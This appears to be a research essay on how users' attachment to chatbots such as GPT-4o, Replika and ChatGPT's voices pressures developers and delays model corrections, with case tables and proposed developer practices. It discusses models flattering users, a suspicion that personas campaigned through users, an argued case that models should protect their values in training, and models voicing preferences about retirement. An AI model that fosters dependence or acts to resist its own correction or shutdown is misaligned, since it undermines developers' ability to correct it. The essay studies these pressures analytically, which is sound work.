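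Farquhar and colleagues, following earlier work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, use a broader definition of intention. They treat a system as influencing something intentionally if it has an incentive to do so and does influence it, regardless of what goes on inside the system. By that standard, a model trained on ratings could intentionally influence its users' moods. But it would not have intentionally caused a protest, because the protest had no effect on its reward.

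The argument about indirect advocacy concerns an effect on OpenAI's ability to correct the model, and an accidental effect can be just as large as a deliberate one. The argument therefore doesn't need the word "manipulation" in either sense. But intent does affect the remedy. If there are no plots, searching transcripts for them will not help, and a developer would have to change what it rewards in training.

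However, a developer shouldn't try to prevent every change in what users want. Krueger and colleagues note that removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences is different from giving it an incentive to preserve them, and they usually favour the first. People should be able to change their minds after hearing a good argument, including one for keeping a model.

### Anger at lost choice

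Lai's findings support a different explanation of the protest, that people were angry because OpenAI had taken away a choice. If that anger accounts for most of the pressure, the first premise matters much less, and warmth or flattery would give a model little protection.

This probably explains some of the August protest, but the argument requires only that attachment added enough pressure to affect the outcome. OpenAI rushed to restore GPT-4o before most other models, which is some evidence that attachment had this effect, though the model's long run as the default could also explain the rush.

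If lost choice is the main cause of the protests, long notice and a real say in the decision should prevent most of them. If attachment is the main cause, many people will still object after months of warning. The February campaign is only a partial test of these predictions, because OpenAI gave users two weeks' notice and no say in the decision.

### The eventual retirement

GPT-4o's defenders eventually lost, which is a serious problem for any strong version of the argument. If users couldn't keep a model as widely loved as GPT-4o in ChatGPT, indirect advocacy seems to have limited power.

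The August protest did win a delay, and a delay can be harmful if a model is dangerous enough. OpenAI could also ignore the February campaign because it had little revenue at risk. A smaller company that depended on one beloved model might not be able to, so we can't infer from GPT-4o's retirement what would happen there.

GPT-4o's supporters may also have influenced its successors, because OpenAI used their feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Traits that users love can be copied into later models this way. The toy example did not include such copying.

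Whether that is a safety problem depends on which traits OpenAI copied. OpenAI described them as warmth, conversational style and help with creative ideas, none of which is a fault in itself. If OpenAI kept these traits while reducing flattery, the protest improved the later models without undoing the correction. But if some of the flattery returned with the warmth, GPT-4o's defenders partly undid the correction even though the model was retired.

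### Whether corrigibility belongs to the model alone

Suppose a developer decides to shut down two models, and both behave identically, without resisting, deceiving anyone or asking for help. One has few regular users, while the other has a million who will cancel their subscriptions if it is shut down. The developer will find the second much harder to withdraw, but it isn't obvious whether that makes the second model less corrigible.

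On the usual definition of corrigibility, users' advocacy for a model doesn't make the model less corrigible. Soares and colleagues describe corrigibility as a property of an AI system and its conduct towards its creators. This narrow definition is practical because a developer can test a model's conduct before release but can't know in advance how the public will react. It also keeps responsibility clear. If a company puts off a necessary correction because it fears losing money, the company has failed and shouldn't be able to blame the model. A broader definition would also risk treating users as faulty components whenever they disagreed with the developer.

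The case for a broader definition starts from the purpose of corrigibility. The post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* proposes that benevolent models should protect their own values during training. One commenter objected that corrigibility lets people recover if they get a model's alignment wrong. Recovery requires both a cooperative model and a developer willing and able to act. The developer's users and finances affect both its willingness and its ability.

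The fourth requirement in *Corrigibility*, that a system preserve its programmers' ability to correct it, could be read as either ruling out or allowing a model that gains advocates. A model whose manner predictably creates opposition to its own correction arguably weakens that ability. But the paper also accepts that an action can make shutdown less likely without being manipulative, and a model that gains support by being useful seems to be an example.

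It seems better to keep the word "corrigibility" for the model and to ask separately whether the arrangement of model, users and developer allows correction. On the available evidence, GPT-4o did nothing to stop OpenAI from removing it, so its conduct gives little reason to call it incorrigible. The arrangement was harder to correct, since OpenAI reversed one removal within a day and kept the model for another six months. Separating the two questions also shows a possible remedy, because a developer can make corrections easier by changing how it treats its users, even if it doesn't alter the model.

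### Earned and induced loyalty

Why people are loyal to a model matters a great deal. Loyalty is earned to the extent that it rests on benefits people would still value if they knew how the model had won them over, and induced to the extent that it comes from flattery or dependence without such benefits. One person can feel both kinds at once, and a petition signature doesn't distinguish them.

In the post about attachment that Kellogg reproduced, Altman suggested a way to tell them apart. He wrote that OpenAI could be proud of ChatGPT if people got good advice, made progress towards their own goals and became more satisfied with their lives over several years, even if they relied on it a lot. He thought it would be bad if people felt better after a conversation while the chatbot was nudging them away from their long-term wellbeing, however they defined it. He also worried about users who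 wanted to use ChatGPT less but felt unable to.

Under these standards, heavy use is not a harm in itself. A disabled person who uses a model every day because its predictable replies help them may have very good reasons for loyalty. The results of Kirk and colleagues are more worrying because people became more reluctant to lose a warm model without any detectable gain in emotional health, which is roughly what induced loyalty would look like.

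Several tests could help to separate the two:

- Researchers running a withdrawal trial with flattering and candid models could compare people's wellbeing as well as their willingness to defend the model.
- They could tell users about a specific fault and measure whether support falls. Earned loyalty should respond to good evidence of harm.
- They could ask users again after several weeks without the model, when some of the distress of losing it may have passed.
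- They could show users unlabelled replies from the old model and its replacement. People who can't tell them apart may be attached to the name or a shared history more than to the model's manner.

None of these tests is decisive on its own. Someone can reasonably value a shared history with the old model, for example, even if a new model writes equally well. A person who rejects evidence of a fault may distrust the company that provides it, as many Keep4o supporters had come to distrust OpenAI.

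The first test would at least show how much of a campaign flattery had caused. Suppose 10% of people with a candid model signed a petition to keep it, compared with 15% of those with a flattering but equally useful one. Flattery would then account for

(15 − 10) / 15 = 1/3

of the signatures in the second group. This would help a developer decide how much weight to give the petition, but it couldn't identify which people had signed because of flattery, so it would not justify ignoring any particular user.

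Altman thought OpenAI was well placed to measure whether its product was good for users because ChatGPT could talk to them about their short- and long-term goals. But a model that flatters people would be poorly suited to asking them about this. Independent researchers would be better placed to ask, and they should ask people who have stopped using the model as well as those campaigning to keep it.

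## Other withdrawn models and what developers changed

Companies have withdrawn many other chatbots and features that people liked. Comparing these cases with GPT-4o's helps show whether protest depends on flattery, and whether the way a company handles a withdrawal affects how strongly people oppose it. As of early December 2026, two of the withdrawals in this table had not yet happened.

| What users lost | Notice | Main kind of bond | Reaction | Outcome |
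|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play, February 2023 | None | Romantic | Intense protest and distress | Restored for existing users in March |
| The Soulmate app, September 2023 | Short | Companionship | Grief | App closed |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, July 2025 | Six months | Fondness for its character | Mock funeral | Model retired |
| ChatGPT's Standard Voice, September 2025 | 30 days | Comfort and work | Many complaints | Postponed |
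| GPT-4.5, June 2026 | 30 days | Unclear | Some disappointment | No known reversal |
| o3, August 2026 | 90 days | Mostly work | Little known protest | No known reversal |
| GPT-5.5, October 2026 | At least ten days | Mostly work | Complaints about cost and a forced move | Removed from ChatGPT, kept in the API |
| Standard and Advanced Voice, December 2026 | 31 days | Comfort and work | Small, organised protest | Due to end on 11 December |
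| GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | 30 days | Unclear | Complaints that its successor is worse | Due to leave ChatGPT on 23 December, with exceptions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unknown | Reasoning and creative work | Pleas to keep it | Unknown |

### Replika and Soulmate

Replika is the closest precedent because its users persuaded its developer, Luka, to undo part of a safety measure. In February 2023 Luka began filtering erotic role-play out of its companions' replies without warning users. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said the filters were meant to keep the app safe. Users complained that their companions had turned cold, and moderators of the main Reddit group posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, according to Reuters'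 *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023), Luka let people who had joined before 1 February go back to the earlier version.

All four conditions for indirect advocacy arguably hold here. Users had romantic attachments, they protested, the company changed its decision, and the original decision was a correction. But Luka had also advertised the app with sexual content, so its customers had an ordinary complaint about losing something they had paid for. The reversal was also partial. New users still got the filtered version, so the group with access to the old behaviour could not grow.

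Soulmate, another companion app, closed at the end of September 2023. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, asked its users about the loss for *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). Their reactions ranged from indifference to something close to bereavement, and some tried to recreate their companion in another app. Participants chose to take part, so the study can't show how common grief was, but it shows that people can be strongly attached to a chatbot without having any power over its future. Users had little to gain from lobbying because the whole service was ending, and the closure was not a correction of the companions' behaviour.

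### ChatGPT's voices

Standard Voice Mode turned a user's speech into text, had ChatGPT's main model write a reply, and read that reply aloud. Advanced Voice Mode handled speech in a single process and often paraphrased. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode* reported that when OpenAI planned to drop the older mode in 2025, some people missed its warmth and others missed hearing the full written answer word for word.

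Attachment and practical reliance are both common in these complaints. In *Concern*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user explained that they had connected ChatGPT to their note-taking and accounting software, and that these connections didn't work in the newer mode. In another thread, *Advanced voice versus standard voice*, a subscriber grieving over the announcement said of their post that "the Standard voice helped me write it". By this account, the product helped draft a plea for its own preservation, although the user had evidently already decided to protest.

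Users were attached at least partly to the sound of Standard Voice. The user with the accounting software valued it for reading out accurate replies from GPT-5, so GPT-4o's manner can't explain that loyalty. TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard* quoted another user who had found a voice called Cove comforting for more than a year and described it as calm, neutral and consistent.

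OpenAI postponed the retirement of Standard Voice Mode in September 2025. A petition, *Keep ChatGPT’s Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Original Voices PERMANENT*, argued that a pause was not enough. On 10 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would end both older voice modes on 11 December in favour of the newer GPT-Live. If it keeps to that date, the 2025 protest will have delayed the retirement by 458 days, compared with 190 for GPT-4o. OpenAI gave no safety reason for the retirement in either year, so the delay did not obstruct a correction.

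By November 2026, nearly everyone who talked to ChatGPT aloud was using GPT-Live, according to OpenAI's figures in McNeal (2026), *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* describes the protesters as "small but vocal".

They were also more careful about what they said. A new petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), is organised by someone who runs a Reddit group with more than 1,100 members. It asks supporters not to threaten self-harm or focus on ChatGPT as a romantic partner or only companion. It warns that such messages could turn the discussion towards AI safety, and recommends writing about work, accessibility and cancelled subscriptions instead.

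This is sensible campaigning, and the organiser asks people to be truthful about whether they would cancel. But it makes later protests harder to study. If attached users learn to give practical reasons, researchers who sort posts by stated reason will find less attachment even if there is just as much. The #keep4o posts of August 2025, written before anyone had organised users this way, may be more candid.

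### Models used mainly for work

OpenAI announced on 28 May 2026 that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT after 30 days and o3 after 90. *Easing Compute Capacity Constraints* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to free computing capacity, and that developers thought they could manage without o3 but many users were disappointed. GPT-4.5 may have received the shorter notice because it needed so many processors. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade while phasing out two* (2026) noted that OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4.5 from the API, so people who liked it had no other way to use it. Even so, no campaign comparable to Keep4o is known to have followed.

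OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT after less than six months, though programmers could still use it through the API. The company had promoted the model for hard practical work, and the complaints about its withdrawal were also practical. 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, objected that ChatGPT users had no option to keep the old model. It also argued that switching would cost customers more because newer models use more text for their internal reasoning.

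The reaction to GPT-5.6 Sol sounded more emotional. OpenAI announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire the model, which it had launched in July for coding, research and other complex work. *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans considered its successor, GPT-6.2, inferior and called the change "painful". The word could equally describe grief or the nuisance of rebuilding a routine for the second time in a few months.

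Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has defenders too. A user argued in a post on the company's developer forum, *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, that nothing could replace the model's reasoning, creative depth and style. The user took this argument from Keep4o, which had contributed to a submission to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, and warned Google not to repeat OpenAI's mistake. The only person who replied suggested using the official feedback form. The user mentioned many other complaints, but we can't tell from one post how many there were.

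### Claude's admirers

Anthropic's models have also inspired affection. In August 2025, shortly after Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet, about 200 people attended a mock funeral for it in San Francisco, according to Wired's *Claude Fans Threw a Funeral for Anthropic's Retired AI Model* (2025). The event was partly a joke, and it didn't put pressure on Anthropic the way the GPT-4o campaign, which began a few days later, did on OpenAI. Anthropic had given API customers six months' notice, but it also had far fewer users than OpenAI, so the smaller reaction doesn't prove that the long notice limited the backlash.

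Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, 量子位 reported. If users' fondness influenced that choice, it is a small example of selection for models that people love. But Anthropic had not described the model as faulty, so keeping it available did not block a correction.

### Whether protest follows flattery

People protest over models that have no reputation for flattery. GPT-5.5's users complained about money, and an admirer of Cove liked its neutrality. The long dispute over Standard Voice suggests that people can protest simply because they want to keep a familiar interface, and can even win a delay.

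Flattery or warmth may matter more for how long a protest lasts and how personal it becomes. The longest campaign was for GPT-4o, the model best known for flattery, and some of the worst distress was among users of Replika, an app built for companionship. But even if GPT-4o had been less flattering, its retirement would probably have been more contentious than most because it had been the default for so long.

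Ten cases are too few to separate these explanations, particularly when six come from one company and involve many of the same customers. Nobody has measured flattery and protest consistently across them. One case involved a missing feature, one involved a seemingly futile hope that a closing app would be rescued, and others involved ordinary product updates.

The cases also influenced one another, since the plea for Gemini copied Keep4o's arguments. They include only withdrawals that people noticed. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on the same day as GPT-4o, and neither retirement is known to have prompted a campaign.

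### Notice

OpenAI promised after the August 2025 backlash to give notice, and in 2026 ChatGPT users usually got about a month.

Advance notice makes people less likely to protest when they lose a model, because it gives them time to rearrange their work. It probably helps less with users who are attached to the model, and it also gives opponents time to organise a campaign.

The main drawback of advance notice is that a faulty model stays in use longer. A month's delay does little harm if a company is retiring a model to save money, but it could do a lot if the model is encouraging delusions. OpenAI's API policy addresses this by allowing faster removal for safety reasons. A similar rule for ChatGPT would be most credible if OpenAI had to name the fault. Otherwise, users could reasonably suspect the company of citing safety whenever giving notice was inconvenient.

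Developers can also give notice by telling people at the outset how long a model will last. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, a help page for people losing a model, tells users that the company has historically deprecated most models about a year after release. OpenAI now retires its models sooner than it used to. GPT-5.6 Sol will have been in ChatGPT for 167 days if OpenAI removes it on schedule, compared with 641 days for GPT-4o. This gives users less time to form bonds with a model, but people who use the models for work have to test replacements more often.

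### Keeping the old model for a while

When OpenAI launched GPT-Live in July 2026, it made the new mode the default and kept the older ones available, according to a copy of its announcement in *OpenAI News*. Most people had switched by the time it announced the older modes' retirement four months later. With this approach, protest has less influence on the company's decision because fewer customers are left to object. The company can also fix faults in the replacement before anyone has to depend on it.

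The people who remain are likely to be those most attached to the old product. That hardly matters for a harmless voice, but when a model has a safety fault, the users most at risk keep their access longest. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that they may also become more reluctant to lose it in the meantime. Temporary access therefore suits commercial retirements better than corrections. A company that still needs to offer it could close the old model to new users, as Luka did, and send risky conversations to a safer model.

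### Help with moving

Anthropic suggests that users try newer models as soon as it announces a retirement, and compare the models on the conversations they care about most. They can let the new model search their past chats, or store instructions and background documents for it. People who can't describe what they liked about the old model can ask Claude to read their favourite conversations and write instructions for itself. The company admits that these methods can't fully reproduce a particular model, and that losing one is a real loss to some users.

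OpenAI's help is more automatic. OpenAI moved old conversations, and the customised assistants that people had built on GPT-4o, to the nearest newer model.

If developers help attached users carry more of the relationship over to a new model, those users have less reason to protest the old model's retirement. The risk is that the old model's flattery carries over too. Someone whose favourite conversations were full of undeserved praise could end up with instructions telling the new model to flatter them, which would undo the correction for that user. A developer could reduce this risk by carrying over facts, projects and tone, but not instructions to agree with everything.

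### Rules against fostering reliance

OpenAI's Model Spec has addressed reliance directly since 27 October 2025, when it added a section called "Respect real-world ties". According to OpenAI, the section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even with users who see the assistant as a companion. Its examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. The section has "root" authority, the highest level, so OpenAI does not allow developers or users to override it, even when a user asks for a devoted partner.

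The rule addresses the first link in the chain, between a model's behaviour and users' attachment. But a written rule is only as effective as the training behind it, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its models do not yet fully follow it. A model could also obey the rule and still cause attachment, since moderate warmth was enough to do so in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

Applying a strict rule to an existing companion could cause the kind of grief that participants in a study by De Freitas and colleagues expected when they imagined a companion turning cold. Building the rule into a new model before anyone has a history with it would be kinder. Some lonely or disabled users may also lose a manner that helped them.

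OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new version also includes a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026).

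That principle makes direct advocacy less likely but doesn't address indirect advocacy. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so it probably doesn't mark a large change in how OpenAI handles attachment.

### Correcting a model early or in place

A developer can also correct a model before it has many defenders. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more problematic content. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 lasted about as long. Users had little time to become attached to either, and OpenAI could easily return to the earlier version. Correcting a model this early requires the company's tests to find the fault within days, which is hardest for slow effects such as emotional dependence.

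Developers can avoid retiring a model by correcting it in place. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for free users and subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's notices. OpenAI left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged and did not explain the difference.

An update like this leaves the model's name on the menu, so a campaign has less to rally around. But users who depend on predictable replies may find it worse than an announced retirement, because their model changes without advance notice. Thousands of #keep4o posts objected to such changes. Publishing a note for each change, as OpenAI did here, partly addresses the objection.

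### Anthropic's commitments to retired models

量子位 notes that Anthropic's November 2025 promise to preserve its models' weights also covers models used widely inside the company. Anthropic's reasons included the loss to users who value a particular model, the needs of researchers, and the possible welfare of the models. It also hoped to give models less reason to resist being shut down.

For users, preservation weakens the link between attachment and protest because a retirement no longer has to be final. Storage is cheap. A model with a trillion weights, each taking up two bytes, would need

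10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The company must also protect the file from theft and keep software that can run it. Keeping a model available to the public costs far more.

Preserving a model's weights might also prolong a campaign to bring it back. Anthropic hopes to make past models available again one day, and people who believe a model could return have a reason to keep asking. But the company controls the weights, so it can refuse or bring a model back with restrictions.

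Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it. Staff ask about the model's development and use, and record any preferences it expresses about future models, but the company doesn't promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who valued particular models, and Anthropic then produced its help page. Claude Opus 3 expressed a wish to keep writing, and the company gave it a blog within weeks.

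The interviews don't clearly weaken any link in the chain. They invite the model to advocate directly, but to the developer, who can judge what it says, instead of to users who might feel obliged to act on it. This helps safety because a model that argued strongly against its retirement would give its developer a reason to examine it. Publishing the results has drawbacks. Readers of a retired model's blog may become fonder of it, and a company that grants one model's request will find it harder to explain why it refused another's.

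### Releasing GPT-4o's weights

Some Keep4o supporters want OpenAI to give up control of the model entirely. On 7 October 2026 a supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights as an archive, 量子位 reported. The proposal covers the finished model but not its training data, training methods or internal tools. BlueBeba compared this to keeping a cooked dish without demanding the recipe.

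Supporters argue that releasing GPT-4o's weights would cost OpenAI little, because it would no longer have to run the model. BlueBeba also accused the company of inconsistency for treating GPT-4o as too outdated to offer but too valuable to let go. The charge isn't quite fair, since a model can be unprofitable to run and still be useful to competitors or risky to release. But OpenAI doesn't object to releasing weights in principle, since it published those of two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, two days before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

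There is also a good scientific argument for releasing GPT-4o's weights. Kirk and colleagues could adjust Llama's warmth from inside the model only because Meta had released its weights. With GPT-4o's weights, independent researchers could run the same experiment on the model people defended and test the 2025 versions that OpenAI never offered as snapshots.

Earlier proposals differed in how much freedom they would give users. A February 2026 petition asked for a licence limited to non-commercial research, and had 472 signatures by October. In late July a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights group, asked for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the model, including commercially. The coalition pointed out that OpenAI's 2024 system card had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy.

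That argument leaves out persuasion, which OpenAI rated a medium risk and which matters most for attachment. The ratings also describe the 2024 model, while the coalition wants a version from March 2025. Lopez suspected that an update that month encouraged personas to campaign through their users.

Releasing GPT-4o's weights would be irreversible because people could then run the model on computers OpenAI doesn't control. When someone uses GPT-4o through OpenAI, the company's computers produce each reply, so OpenAI can change the weights, add instructions, send a dangerous conversation to another model or switch the service off. It could do none of this to a downloaded copy. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it. Users could also retrain their copies, including to remove the safety training.

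Recalling the copies would be practically impossible. If n people hold one and each independently deletes it on request with probability p, the chance that none survives is pⁿ. With 1,000 copies and a 99% chance of deletion for each,

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. A single surviving copy is enough for people to make more. The law would not help much either. Apache 2.0 grants permission irrevocably, and a research licence would let OpenAI sue people who broke its terms but would not remove the files from their computers.

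Hosting companies would keep some control, because GPT-4o is probably too large for most home computers and many people would have to rent access. A host could add safeguards or withdraw the model, but users could move to a host that did neither. OpenAI could no longer see whether the model was missing signs of a crisis.

Releasing GPT-4o's weights would probably satisfy much of the campaign, but only by removing OpenAI's control over the model, which the campaign is trying to influence. OpenAI could then correct only its own copy, whereas the other practices make a correction easier to carry out or at least leave it possible.

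The opensource4o coalition also made the smaller request that OpenAI promise not to delete the weights while it decides whether to publish them. OpenAI could agree to this without losing control of the model. It could also let outside researchers study GPT-4o on its own computers, which would serve much of the scientific purpose of publishing the weights. Neither step would give attached users their companion back, but both would allow OpenAI to bring the model back later, with whatever safeguards it then thought necessary.
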